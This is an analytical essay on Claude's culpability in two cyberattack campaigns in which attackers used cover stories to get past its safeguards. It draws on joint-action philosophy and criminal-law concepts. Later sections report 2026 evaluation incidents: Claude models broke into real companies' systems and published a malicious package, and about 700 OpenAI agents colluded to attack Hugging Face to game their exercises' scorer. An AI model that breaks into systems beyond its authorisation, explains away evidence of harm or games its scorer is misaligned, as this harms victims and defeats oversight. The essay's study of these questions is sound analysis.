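The two conditions that both campaigns meet are the easiest to see in behaviour. Saying that they meet the meshing condition is a little generous, because Bratman requires the parties to *intend* their plans to fit together. The attackers clearly intended this. A model that follows its user's guide behaves as if it intends this too, but it would behave the same way for an honest user.

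The espionage campaign fails two of the conditions whatever Claude believed. Even if one instance had seen through the cover story, wanted the theft to succeed and said nothing, the operators would still have been relying on Claude to think it was running a test, and they wouldn't have known it was a willing partner. Similarly, a night watchman who secretly hopes that burglars get away with it may be guilty of something, but he and the burglars have no plan together.

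The case that Claude was a co-principal is even weaker for sub-agents with a single narrow task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose rocket research the US government funds because it wants to win the space race. The student cares about a career and a mortgage, not the race, so the research serves the government's aim without the student being committed to it. A sub-agent that checks a list of passwords contributes to an espionage campaign in much the same way, but unlike the student, it has no way to learn about the larger aim.

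### What the lie does to a shared plan

Smooth cooperation is poor evidence of a common aim. Suppose the operators intended "we rob this network" and Claude intended "we test this network". Most of the steps are the same for either purpose, so they could divide up the work, correct each other's mistakes and finish many tasks without any sign of a misunderstanding. Their plans would diverge only at steps that one purpose requires and the other doesn't, such as keeping the secrets they found or demanding money for them.

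A defender of the co-principal view can reply that Bratman allows people to share an intention for different reasons. Perhaps the joint act was getting into the network, and the theft was only the operators' reason for it. Bratman also seems to accept that a shared intention can begin with a lie. When he discusses whether people who share an intention always owe each other something, one of his hard cases is a person whose participation "arises from significant deception". If Ann gets Ben to come to Boston by inventing a party there, they still travel to Boston together. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an activity may no longer count as shared if one person's motive for joining in is too manipulative.

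The reply may well show that Claude and the operators got into the networks together, but it doesn't show that they committed a wrong together. Two men might carry a piano out of a house, one believing they are moving it for the owner and the other stealing it. Even if they have agreed on how to carry it, only the second man is a thief. The carrying is a theft because the owner hasn't agreed to it, which the thief has hidden from his helper. Whether entering a network is a break-in likewise depends on permission. If Claude believed the cover story, the plan it shared with the operators didn't include the lack of permission, so it was not a plan to commit the wrong.

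Bratman's "mafia" example shows how two people can want the same joint outcome without sharing an intention. Each intends that they go for a walk, but plans to make this happen by twisting the other's arm. In the Boston version, each plans to throw the other into the boot of a car. Even if one of them succeeds and they walk down the street side by side, they don't share an intention, because neither means the walk to come about through the other's intention to go.

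Claude's case is closer to another of Bratman's examples than to the body in the car boot, because the attackers needed Claude to cooperate and use its judgement. In this example, one person tricks a friend into taking the train to New York when the friend meant to drive. He relies on the friend's intention to go but bypasses the friend's choice of how to travel. Similarly, the attackers relied on Claude's readiness to test networks but bypassed its training against attacking people who had not agreed to a test. However, the friend still gets to New York, whereas if Claude meant to help the owners find weaknesses in their networks, the campaign achieved nothing Claude intended.

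A deceived partner can still think of himself as part of a team. In one of Searle's examples, a man thinks he is helping a stranger push a stalled car, but the stranger is only stretching his calves before a run. Searle holds that the man still has the kind of intention people have when they act together, even though nobody is acting with him. Similarly, if Claude intended that "we" test the network, it had in mind a team of testers that didn't exist.

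The lie weakens the argument about the ransoms less, since permission to test the church's network would not have covered extorting the church. If Claude took the request for an extortion scheme to be real, it could have shared the attacker's plan to extort the church without sharing a plan to break in. To show that Claude was a co-principal in the whole campaign, a defender of this view would also need evidence that the instances of Claude breaking into later networks knew what the data was for.

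The criminal's veto raises another doubt. The philosopher David Velleman argues that people can intend only what they think is theirs to settle. Claude drew up options and left the choice to the criminal, so it may seem that Claude could not have intended the extortion itself. Bratman answers that people can intend something that also depends on others if they can reliably predict what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to planning to sunbathe on an afternoon when one can expect sunshine. Someone who asks for an extortion scheme will probably use it, so the veto alone doesn't rule out a shared intention.

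### Weaker standards for acting together

A defender can also argue that Bratman asks too much, especially of a partner that isn't human.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz requires only that a person intends to do her part in what a group does. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives his principle that people are accountable for what others do if they "intentionally participate in the wrong they do", whatever difference their own contribution made. Someone who took part in the bombing of Dresden has a lasting moral connection to it, and should feel regret, even if he had no effect on the number of people killed. By this standard, Claude and the criminal would not need interlocking intentions. It would be enough that Claude wrote the ransom demands as its part in an extortion. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with accounts of this kind. If someone's "part"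 is just what she does herself, she can intend to do it while undermining her partner, for example by walking at the agreed pace while tripping up her companion. If it is her part in a *shared* activity, the account relies on the idea it was supposed to explain. Kutz's standard also does not resolve the mismatch of aims, because an instance that believed the cover story intended to do its part in a test. Even when the standard is met, it shows only that someone is accountable for taking part, and the men who bombed Dresden could be accountable in this way without having had any say in the plan.

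Anna Strasser, a philosopher who works on artificial agents, is more concerned with the inequality between the partners. She argues in *Artificial agents in the realm of social cognition* that philosophers have tended to describe social abilities as if only sophisticated adults had them. Researchers already use less demanding notions of commitment, and of understanding other minds, for infants and animals. Strasser proposes to extend the notion of joint action to machines in a similar way. Her paper *From tools to social agents* sets out minimal conditions that an artificial agent would have to meet.

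This approach helps the defender explain how Claude could act jointly with the criminal without fully understanding the criminal's plans. A toddler and her father can lay the table together even though she has only a dim idea of his plans for dinner. Claude kept track of long tasks, reported back and changed its methods when they failed, which is more than a toddler can do. It would be reasonable to say that Claude and the criminal did something together, rather than that the criminal simply used a device. But Strasser gives only necessary conditions, so meeting them would not prove that the two acted jointly.

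The greater difficulty is that meeting a standard low enough to include infants is little evidence of guilt. If the father gets his daughter to help him load stolen televisions into a van, they load the van together, but she shares no blame for the theft. She is a *participant*, someone who takes part in a joint activity whether or not she is to blame for it. If an account includes weaker partners by lowering its mental requirements, then meeting those requirements gives us less reason to blame them.

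Salomone-Sehr, in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, goes further and denies that acting together requires shared intentions. This would remove most of the obstacles in the table. But it might also mean that the bookkeeper in *R v Butt*, who entered false figures in good faith, was acting together with the man who supplied them, even though the bookkeeper was innocent. So even if Claude acted together with the attackers in this sense, that would not make it a co-principal.

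### Whether "accomplice" fits better

An accomplice, unlike a co-principal, doesn't need to share the wrongdoer's plan. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, gives the example of a woman who notices a bank robbery and sees a police car approaching. She has a grudge against the bank, so she distracts the police by pretending to need help. The robbers get away without learning that she exists. She and the robbers did not act together on any ordinary account of joint action, but Anglo-American law can treat her as an accomplice.

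Someone who calls Claude an accomplice therefore doesn't have to show that its intentions interlocked with the criminal's or that everything was in the open. But something in Claude's state of mind must connect it to the crime, and Bazargan-Forward reports that lawyers disagree about what. Some say the accomplice must have the *purpose* of helping the crime succeed, as the American judge Learned Hand held in 1938. Others think it is enough that she *knows* her help will enable the crime, and still others say the requirement varies with the offence.

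If an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, proving that Claude was one would take nearly as much evidence about its aims as proving that it was a co-principal. If an accomplice only has to know about the crime, it would be enough to show that Claude understood it was writing a demand to a real victim. That is a weaker claim, though still hard to establish from outside.

The type of contribution also matters. According to *Complicity and causality*, an accomplice makes a difference *through* a principal, by affecting what the principal does. Claude's suggestions for the church fit this description, because they could harm nobody until the criminal decided to use them. The break-ins don't, because Claude acted on the victims' systems directly, whereas the woman contributed to the bank robbery only through the robbers.

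As with the locksmith, though, helping to plan a ransom can turn an accomplice into a co-principal. A kidnapper might ask an accountant how much a family could afford to pay. If the accountant only answers the question, she seems to be an accomplice. If she also suggests a deadline, asks whether the money has arrived and proposes a new threat when it hasn't, she has made the kidnapping her own project.

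Claude seems to have been somewhere between these two accountants. It did much more than name a figure, since its plans compared several ways of making money and recommended one. Anthropic's simulated version includes a slot for the estimated probability of success, although the simulation is weak evidence of what the real plans contained. But Anthropic doesn't report that Claude chased a payment or pressed the criminal to act on a plan. Claude's thoroughness may also be poor evidence that it cared about the result, because a model that answers ordinary business questions just as thoroughly would produce a detailed plan without caring whether anybody used it.

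The label also matters because a co-principal would have to answer for the whole extortion. Bazargan-Forward argues that one person can be liable for another's conduct because she *authorised* him to act on her behalf, even if she didn't cause what he did. The criminal gave Claude its tasks, so on this account he can be liable for what it foreseeably did in carrying them out. But nothing suggests that Claude authorised the criminal to do anything. If he sold some of the data without telling Claude, for instance, it is hard to see why Claude should answer for the sale as well as for its own work.

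"Accomplice" therefore describes Claude's part in the extortion of the church better than "co-principal" does, provided that Claude understood the request and can be guilty of anything at all. "Co-principal" would be the better description if there were evidence that Claude had adopted the extortion as its own aim. In the espionage campaign, the operators hid even the purpose of the work from Claude, so the published evidence supports calling it a participant at most.

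## What Claude could have known despite the cover stories

Claude's best defence for the break-ins is that it believed the cover stories, but this defence is weaker if it had good reason to doubt them. Honest testers also break into networks, so the useful evidence against the cover stories is anything a tester would have no reason to do or would do differently.

| Sign | Campaign | Could an honest test produce it? |
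|---|---|---|
| Disguising hostile programs as ordinary software | Extortion | Yes. Clients often want to know whether their defences would catch a careful intruder. |
| Ransom notes based on the victim's real finances | Extortion | Only as part of a drill that the client had agreed to |
| Plans for making money from the data | Extortion | Hardly. A tester may estimate what a theft would cost the client, but not what the tester could earn from it. |
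| Sorting stolen data by intelligence value | Espionage | Partly. A tester may show the client what a spy could reach, but a few samples would usually be enough. |
| Creating a hidden account for getting back in | Espionage | Yes, if the client has agreed and the tester removes the account afterwards |

In the extortion campaign, the disguised malware was weak evidence of a crime. Anthropic reports that the criminal used Claude to pass off malicious programs as Microsoft tools, but someone hired to imitate a skilled attacker might do the same. The ransom notes were stronger evidence. They appeared when a victim's machine started up, and each gave a contact address created for that victim. A client could conceivably order such notes as an exercise. The plans for profit were the clearest sign of a crime in either campaign, because no exercise needs a plan for selling the client's data to criminals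 or blackmailing the people named in it.

The signs in the espionage campaign are more ambiguous. Claude created the hidden account and, in Anthropic's example of a database theft, copied scrambled passwords and picked out the accounts with the most privileges. A tester might do any of these things on a small scale and then report them to the client. An honest tester wouldn't give other teams the access, as the operators apparently did, but that happened after the intrusions, and perhaps where Claude couldn't see it.

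Each of the espionage signs has an innocent explanation, so the case against Claude depends on several of them together. That case is weaker if no single instance saw several of them.

### Which part of the system has to know

Companies raise a similar problem. Suppose one clerk at a shipping firm knows what is in a crate, another knows where it is going, and a third knows that the law forbids sending such goods there. None of them knows that the shipment is illegal. Some lawyers would say that the firm knows, because its knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction after the trial judge had told the jury to count the bank's knowledge in this way. Others object that a firm can't have a guilty mind unless at least one person in it does, and none of the clerks does.

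The choice matters a great deal for the espionage campaign. The table is based on the assumptions that Claude can be at fault at all and that the orchestrator was an instance of Claude. Anthropic's accounts leave the second assumption unclear.

| Whose knowledge counts | What it had to go on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent with one task | The task, its results and perhaps the cover story | Innocent, unless the task itself was odd |
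| The orchestrator for one target | The list of tasks and the results | Probably innocent of the break-in, but it should perhaps have questioned the theft |
| All the sessions together | Files on every target, including government agencies in several countries | Should have suspected a crime |

Even the last verdict does not show that Claude knew the attacks were unauthorized. The clerks' three facts together show that the shipment was illegal, but everything in Claude's files together would not show that the targets had refused permission, or that nobody had asked them. Only the operators knew that. A system that included the operators would contain all the facts, but it would no longer be Claude.

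The main reason for adding up a company's knowledge is also weaker here. If courts never did it, a company could protect itself by keeping its departments ignorant of each other's work. In the espionage campaign, the operators built the framework and presented the tasks as routine, so they were the ones who benefited from the sub-agents' ignorance. If an instance of Claude divided up the work, it played a larger part in the arrangement. But splitting a large job into small ones is ordinary engineering, and nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that Claude did it to keep its sub-agents ignorant.

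It makes the most sense to assign blame to the instance that acted, based on what was in its context at the time, because only that instance could have stopped. A file counts against it only if it had loaded the file. Anthropic says that Claude kept a separate context for each target, so perhaps no instance saw the full list of victims. An instance that resumed an intrusion from detailed notes, or wrote up a whole intrusion, is more blameworthy than a sub-agent that tested passwords.

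### Knowledge, recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness

An agent that didn't know of a crime may still be at fault for not knowing. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) separated the main kinds of fault in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case about deep fryers. A company called Pentalpha chose to copy an SEB fryer sold overseas, where products don't usually carry US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The Court held that a jury could find Pentalpha *wilfully blind* to SEB's patent, and that such blindness satisfied a requirement of knowledge.

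The Court's test for wilful blindness has two parts:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

This standard is stricter than recklessness, which requires only that the defendant knew of a serious risk, or negligence, which requires only that the defendant should have known. The Court borrowed wilful blindness from criminal law, where the traditional rationale is that people who shield themselves from the truth are as culpable as people who know it. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy.

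The ransom work is the only part where Claude plausibly knew what it was being used for. An instance that had the church's data in its context and was asked for a way to extort the church had been told the purpose directly. It could still have taken the request for a drill, since the instruction file described the work as testing, but the profit plans make that interpretation strained. For the break-ins, no published evidence shows that any instance knew the owners had not agreed to them.

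To call Claude reckless, we would need some sign that it noticed the risk and carried on. The best evidence would be a passage in its reasoning that raised a doubt about permission, followed by more hacking. Anthropic has published no such passage from either campaign. It does say that the espionage operators had to convince Claude at the start, which suggests that the possibility of misuse came up. But raising a doubt and accepting a plausible answer isn't the same as ignoring the risk.

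Negligence is easier to argue for, because it doesn't depend on what Claude noticed. A competent penetration tester would ask for written permission and a list of the systems she may attack before starting. Anthropic doesn't mention Claude asking for either. The operators could have forged the permission, but Claude would then have had a better excuse. In the espionage campaign, negligence best fits an instance that saw both the break-in and the large-scale sorting of secrets. It hardly fits a sub-agent, which saw too little for even a careful agent to do better.

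Neither campaign offers much evidence of wilful blindness. On the Court's reading, Pentalpha suspected that there was a patent and took steps to avoid confirming it. A sub-agent that sees only a list of passwords has no such suspicion, and it didn't choose to see so little. An orchestrator that misses a pattern hasn't deliberately avoided seeing it. To be wilfully blind, an instance would have to do something like leave a contract file unopened because the file would probably show that the client had never agreed to a test.

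The distinction affects how much blame could follow. A court can treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, whereas a failure to infer is at most negligence, which is not enough for many crimes, including intentional access to a computer without authorisation. The distinction also guards against the hindsight error of assuming, now that we know the campaign was espionage, that every sorted file was a clue Claude must have deliberately ignored.

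### The evaluation breaches of 2026

Anthropic has published far more about the information its models had, and how they reasoned about it, in a different set of intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. No attacker was involved. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

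The three models responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company's system was real but went on attacking it, and took credentials and customer data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet was simulated.
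- An internal research model attacked an unrelated company that it took for part of the exercise. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic attributed the breaches mainly to a false belief. It wrote that the misconfiguration led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, Anthropic revised this account after a longer investigation and disclosed a fourth breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude *said* it believed.

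When Anthropic says that attackers deceived Claude in the 2025 campaigns, it is also inferring a belief from what Claude said and did, and it hasn't published a comparable investigation of the logs from those campaigns. The inference may well be right, but the company has since found that a similar one was too simple.

### How well the models recognised real targets

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a separate instance, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after only three of its actions, or about 1 per cent. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases and ignored the question in the other 27 per cent.

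The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of context, because Anthropic asked the separate instances directly whether the evidence was real, whereas nobody asked Mythos 5 during the incident. But Anthropic also paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of answers. Later the figure fell to almost zero, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

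In this experiment, instances that saw a single fragment judged it better than the instance that had the whole history, because the history included an explanation that the model had already accepted. An instance with more context may therefore not understand more, and dividing up an attack may not hide its purpose. An orchestrator with the whole espionage plan in its context would have had more evidence of a crime than its sub-agents, but it might have been no better at recognising one.

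Summaries can also change whether a model acknowledges real-world effects. Mythos 5's context was compressed twice during the run, and after the second compression the share of answers that acknowledged such effects rose from near zero to about 40 per cent. What a system "knows" across sessions may therefore depend on which details its summaries keep.

Anthropic also edited transcripts and let Mythos 5 continue from them. Some edits, placed just before the model committed to its plan, made it clearer that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said it was real then rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative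 in 22 per cent of runs.

If Mythos 5 were a person, this would look more like recklessness than wilful blindness. The model raised the possibility of real harm and continued. A few times, though not when it was about to do harm, it reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. It never systematically tested whether the environment was real. This conduct resembles the "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that the U.S. Supreme Court held was not enough for wilful blindness, because a person can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid the truth.

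The internal research model is even further from wilful blindness, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It then misread the results. Separate instances judged that 66 per cent of its evidence indicated a real system, while the model itself had read only 31 per cent that way. Its decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

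### How the models treated permission

The attackers of 2025 claimed to have permission and never said that their targets were simulated, so Opus 4.7 is the closest comparison. It knew that its target was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the names matched.

Anthropic paused this transcript too and asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the system. The model said yes 75 per cent of the time and was unsure the rest of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. Yet when Anthropic replayed key moments without asking anything, the model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of runs.

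Opus 4.7 could therefore see that it lacked permission, but it almost never considered this unprompted. We would call this negligence in a human professional. Asking Claude a similar question in 2025 might not have exposed the lie, because Claude could have answered that its users worked for a security firm and that the client had agreed. It could still have pointed out that it had only the users' word for this.

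Another experiment tested which clues would stop the attack. Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unmodified runs, and in 67 per cent when the experiment added a registration record that showed an established business. The rate fell to 23 per cent when the target's system gave notice that access was not permitted, and in nearly all the runs where the model still acted, it only read pages or data. The rate fell to zero when a direct message from the user's side forbade access.

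These results give some support to the view that a false claim of permission could have made a difference in 2025, since this model's conduct depended much more on permission than on whether the target was real. They also show that a model can respond to a warning on the target's own system. Many companies display such warnings at login, and Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude came across any in the two campaigns. But a warning wouldn't have proved that the claim of permission was false, because clients rarely take warnings down for a test, so honest testers see them too.

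All these experiments have limits. Anthropic was studying its own models, relied heavily on AI systems to classify the results, and could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. The models are also newer than the ones available to the attackers, and nobody was deliberately lying to them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

### A mistake that nobody planted

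Suppose a props assistant sincerely but wrongly tells an actor that a gun is loaded with blanks, and the actor fires it on stage. He is as innocent of that first shot as he would be if the assistant had lied. Whether a mistaken belief excuses someone depends on what they believed and how reasonable the belief was, not on whether anyone deceived them. If the actor then sees a hole in the scenery and fires again, the assistant's assurance is a much weaker excuse.

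The models in the evaluations were in a similar position. They had a good excuse for their first contact with a real system, because Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. Mythos 5's excuse weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and it was weaker still if the model held on to the belief because of a drive to finish the task. Opus 4.7 had a poorer excuse, because nobody had told it that the real company had agreed to an attack. Claude had more reason to think the work was authorized in 2025, when people who claimed to be security professionals vouched for it.

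Nobody deceived the models in 2026, and that makes a bigger difference to who else is to blame. The 2025 attackers intended the break-ins, so they are fully guilty even if Claude is excused. No person intended the 2026 breaches. Anthropic and Irregular may have been careless in failing to check the connection or watch the tests, but carelessness is a lesser fault than planning a crime. If the models are excused, or cannot be blamed at all, no one is guilty of deliberately breaking into those companies.

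The comparison also raises doubt about how much of Claude's behavior the lie explains. In September, Anthropic compared its models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, running each scenario five times. An AI grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released a few months before the espionage campaign, were among the worst. They belonged to a group of older models with median scores mostly between 5 and 7. Two of the newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had median scores of 1.

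The scenarios are only a rough guide to the campaigns, which involved human liars and different tasks. But if the models of 2025 tended to explain away evidence that would have stopped their work, the attackers didn't have to deceive Claude at every step. Claude may have started because of their lie and continued partly because of its own bias towards finishing the job.

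## Whether Claude held the attackers' aim

An agent can be biased towards finishing a job without wanting what the job is for. A courier can be determined to deliver every parcel on his round and have no interest in what is inside them. People who call Claude a co-principal need to show that it had something more like an interest in what the attackers were trying to achieve.

The records of the two campaigns could show an aim in three senses, each stronger than the last:

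1. Claude carried out steps that led to a result, as a wind-up car rolls towards the wall in front of it.
2. It adapted the steps so that the result would still come about, as a navigation app does when the driver misses a turn.
3. It wanted the result, as the driver wants to get home.

The published accounts describe Claude working toward the attackers' aims. In the extortion campaign, Claude copied the files, wrote the demands, and changed its methods when the first ones failed. Anthropic says that Claude could "optimize extortion strategies based on real-time analysis of stolen data". In the espionage campaign, Claude worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems. Neither account shows that Claude wanted anything. Anthropic's phrase "maximized pressure on victims" describes the strategies, not Claude's motives.

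Adapting to reach an outcome can be misleading evidence of wanting it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to get there, so it seemed to be after the coin. But when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level. Similarly, as long as the attackers asked only for things that served their crimes, a model that wanted to do as it was asked would look just like one that wanted the crimes to succeed.

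### A definition of intention

Ward and colleagues propose a way to tell such cases apart. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if securing that outcome by other means would remove its reason for acting as it did. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still have started the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

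In simplified symbols, the agent intends an outcome O if

E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, O fixed)

Here π is what the agent did, π′ is something it could have done instead, and U is how good the result is from the agent's point of view. E is the expected value, and "O fixed" means that O happens just as it would have under π. The inequality must hold for at least one π′. O must also include only what is necessary for the inequality to hold, which excludes side effects such as the car.

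To apply this to the ransom, suppose that writing a demand takes an agent 1 unit of effort, that the demand always works, and that the agent values what it cares about at 10 units. These made-up figures show how the answer depends on what the agent cares about.

| What the agent cares about | Writes the demand | Does nothing | Does nothing, but the victim pays anyway | Did it intend the payment? |
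|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the money | 9 | 0 | 10 | Yes, because 9 ≤ 10 |
| Its user having the money | 9 | 0 | 10 | Yes, because 9 ≤ 10 |
| Completing its user's request | 9 | 0 | 0 | No, because 9 > 0 |

The criminal belongs in the first row of the table, and Claude could belong in the second or the third. An agent in any of the three rows would write the same demand, so the demand doesn't show which row Claude belongs in.

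Under this definition, what an agent intends also depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues use an old example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, an instance of Claude that believed the cover story didn't intend to rob anyone by breaking into a network, whatever it might have wanted in other circumstances. The definition is therefore most useful for the ransom work, where the cover story explains the least of what Claude did.

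### The ransom test

Nobody knows what Claude values, or therefore which row it belongs in. But Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's values. An observer guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then behaves differently.

They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4 after giving it the goal of making a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed and stopped hinting if the user suggested a banana, but kept steering him towards one if he suggested an apple. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", so it first tried to get him to say "monkey". By this test, GPT-4 intended to make him say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

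A researcher could test Claude in a similar way with a simulated victim. She would start just after the criminal has asked for a ransom demand, add a sign that the victim has already paid, and let the model continue. The criminal's request would have to stand, because any assistant would stop if its user withdrew it. If the model wrote the demand anyway, getting the victim to pay was probably not its main reason for writing. If it pointed out that the money had arrived and did not write the demand, getting the victim to pay was probably at least part of the reason.

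The result could still mislead, as another GPT-4 example shows. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known all along, and the mention of the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm. News of a paid ransom might similarly alert Claude to the crime, and it would then stop for a reason unrelated to the money. The researcher would therefore also need to test a case in which the victim refuses to pay, because if Claude stopped in both cases, the payment wasn't the reason.

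An agent may also act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. In another example from the paper, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. If Claude wrote the demand partly because the criminal asked and partly because it would bring in money, securing the payment alone might change nothing. The researcher would have to vary the reasons both separately and together.

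Claude moving on to another victim would not prove much either, since the criminal may have told it to. How Claude treats a victim who has paid matters more. In Anthropic's simulated documents, the extortionist promises to delete the data on payment, but one of the profit plans also involves threatening individual donors while extorting their organisation. Stopping after payment would suggest that Claude wanted the payment. Threatening the donors anyway might mean that it wanted more money, or only that it was following the plan.

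The best existing evidence would be a log of a real session that continued after a victim had paid. Anthropic has published neither such a log nor the results of a ransom test, so no published evidence shows whether Claude would have carried on. Outsiders could run the test if they had access to the model and the original logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents.

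### Three readings of a model's aims

Even if Claude passed the test, people would disagree about what this meant. Some might say that it was playing a role, others that the aim was a useful way to predict its behaviour, and others that it really had an aim but had borrowed it from the criminal.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave an early statement of the first reading in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can say the character wants something without claiming that the underlying model does. This suits the two campaigns, since the cover stories cast Claude as a security tester looking for weaknesses on a client's behalf. When the extortionist asked how to extort the church, the role changed to something like a criminal's adviser.

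Playing a role does little to excuse a person who knowingly causes harm. An actor who plays a poisoner and knowingly puts real poison in a colleague's glass is a poisoner. We blame him because he has knowledge and intentions of his own, separate from his character's. If a model has none of its own, the role-play reading is a version of the tool view. If it does, we still need to ask what it knew and wanted, even if it was playing a role.

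The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic statement of the second reading. In his view, a system has an aim if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that aim. For example, the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win, and we don't need to establish separately whether it really does. Ward and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the more a system behaves like a rational agent, the better their behavioural test suits it.

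On this reading, Claude's aim is the one that best predicts its behaviour. "Claude wants the victims to pay" and "Claude wants to complete what its user asks" both predict most of what Anthropic describes, but the second also predicts what Claude does for someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed. It needs an exception for requests Claude refuses, but it doesn't need a new aim for each user.

The false results in the espionage campaign are also slight evidence that Claude was mainly trying to finish its tasks and did not share the attackers' aim. An agent that wanted the operators to have real secrets would have had good reason to check its findings, whereas one that was mainly trying to finish its tasks might not have bothered. The evidence is only slight because an agent can want something and be bad at getting it.

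On the third reading, Claude did have an aim, but only because the criminal gave it one, just as GPT-4 pursued "banana" only because the researchers told it to. Models may also have aims from their training. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin, it told him to call for help, but when he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it answered his question. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek help, although nobody in the conversation had given it that goal.

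The ransom test can't distinguish a borrowed aim from one of Claude's own, because in both cases Claude would stop once the money arrived. A better test is how Claude would respond if the criminal changed his mind. If it left the church alone when he told it to, its aim was probably borrowed, but if it argued with him or carried on in secret, the aim had become its own. Anthropic doesn't report Claude resisting in either way, but it also doesn't say whether the criminal ever called off an attack.

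Getting its aim from the attackers would not make Claude innocent. A hired killer who wants his victim dead only because the client does, and who would stop if the client cancelled, is still a murderer. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a co-principal can take up a plan that somebody else made. If an instance of Claude knew that the church was a real victim and worked to get it to pay, it could still have taken part in the extortion, even though the criminal started it and supplied the aim. To be guilty, Claude would also have to be capable of guilt, and to share the criminal's intention it would have to meet Bratman's conditions, which require more than a matching aim.

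Claude may have adopted the attackers' aim, or it may have wanted to complete the requests it was given, and the published evidence fits both explanations. The evidence does not support the idea that Claude had an independent interest in the ransoms.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without any human ordering them to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which each agent must get its flag by exploiting a specified flaw in a target program. The exercises' designers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

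METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart then found one another on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They hoped to learn how the automated scorer for their exercises worked so that they could trick it.

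METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 said they joined partly to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Finding out about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and getting solutions or records was the main motive for about 30 per cent.

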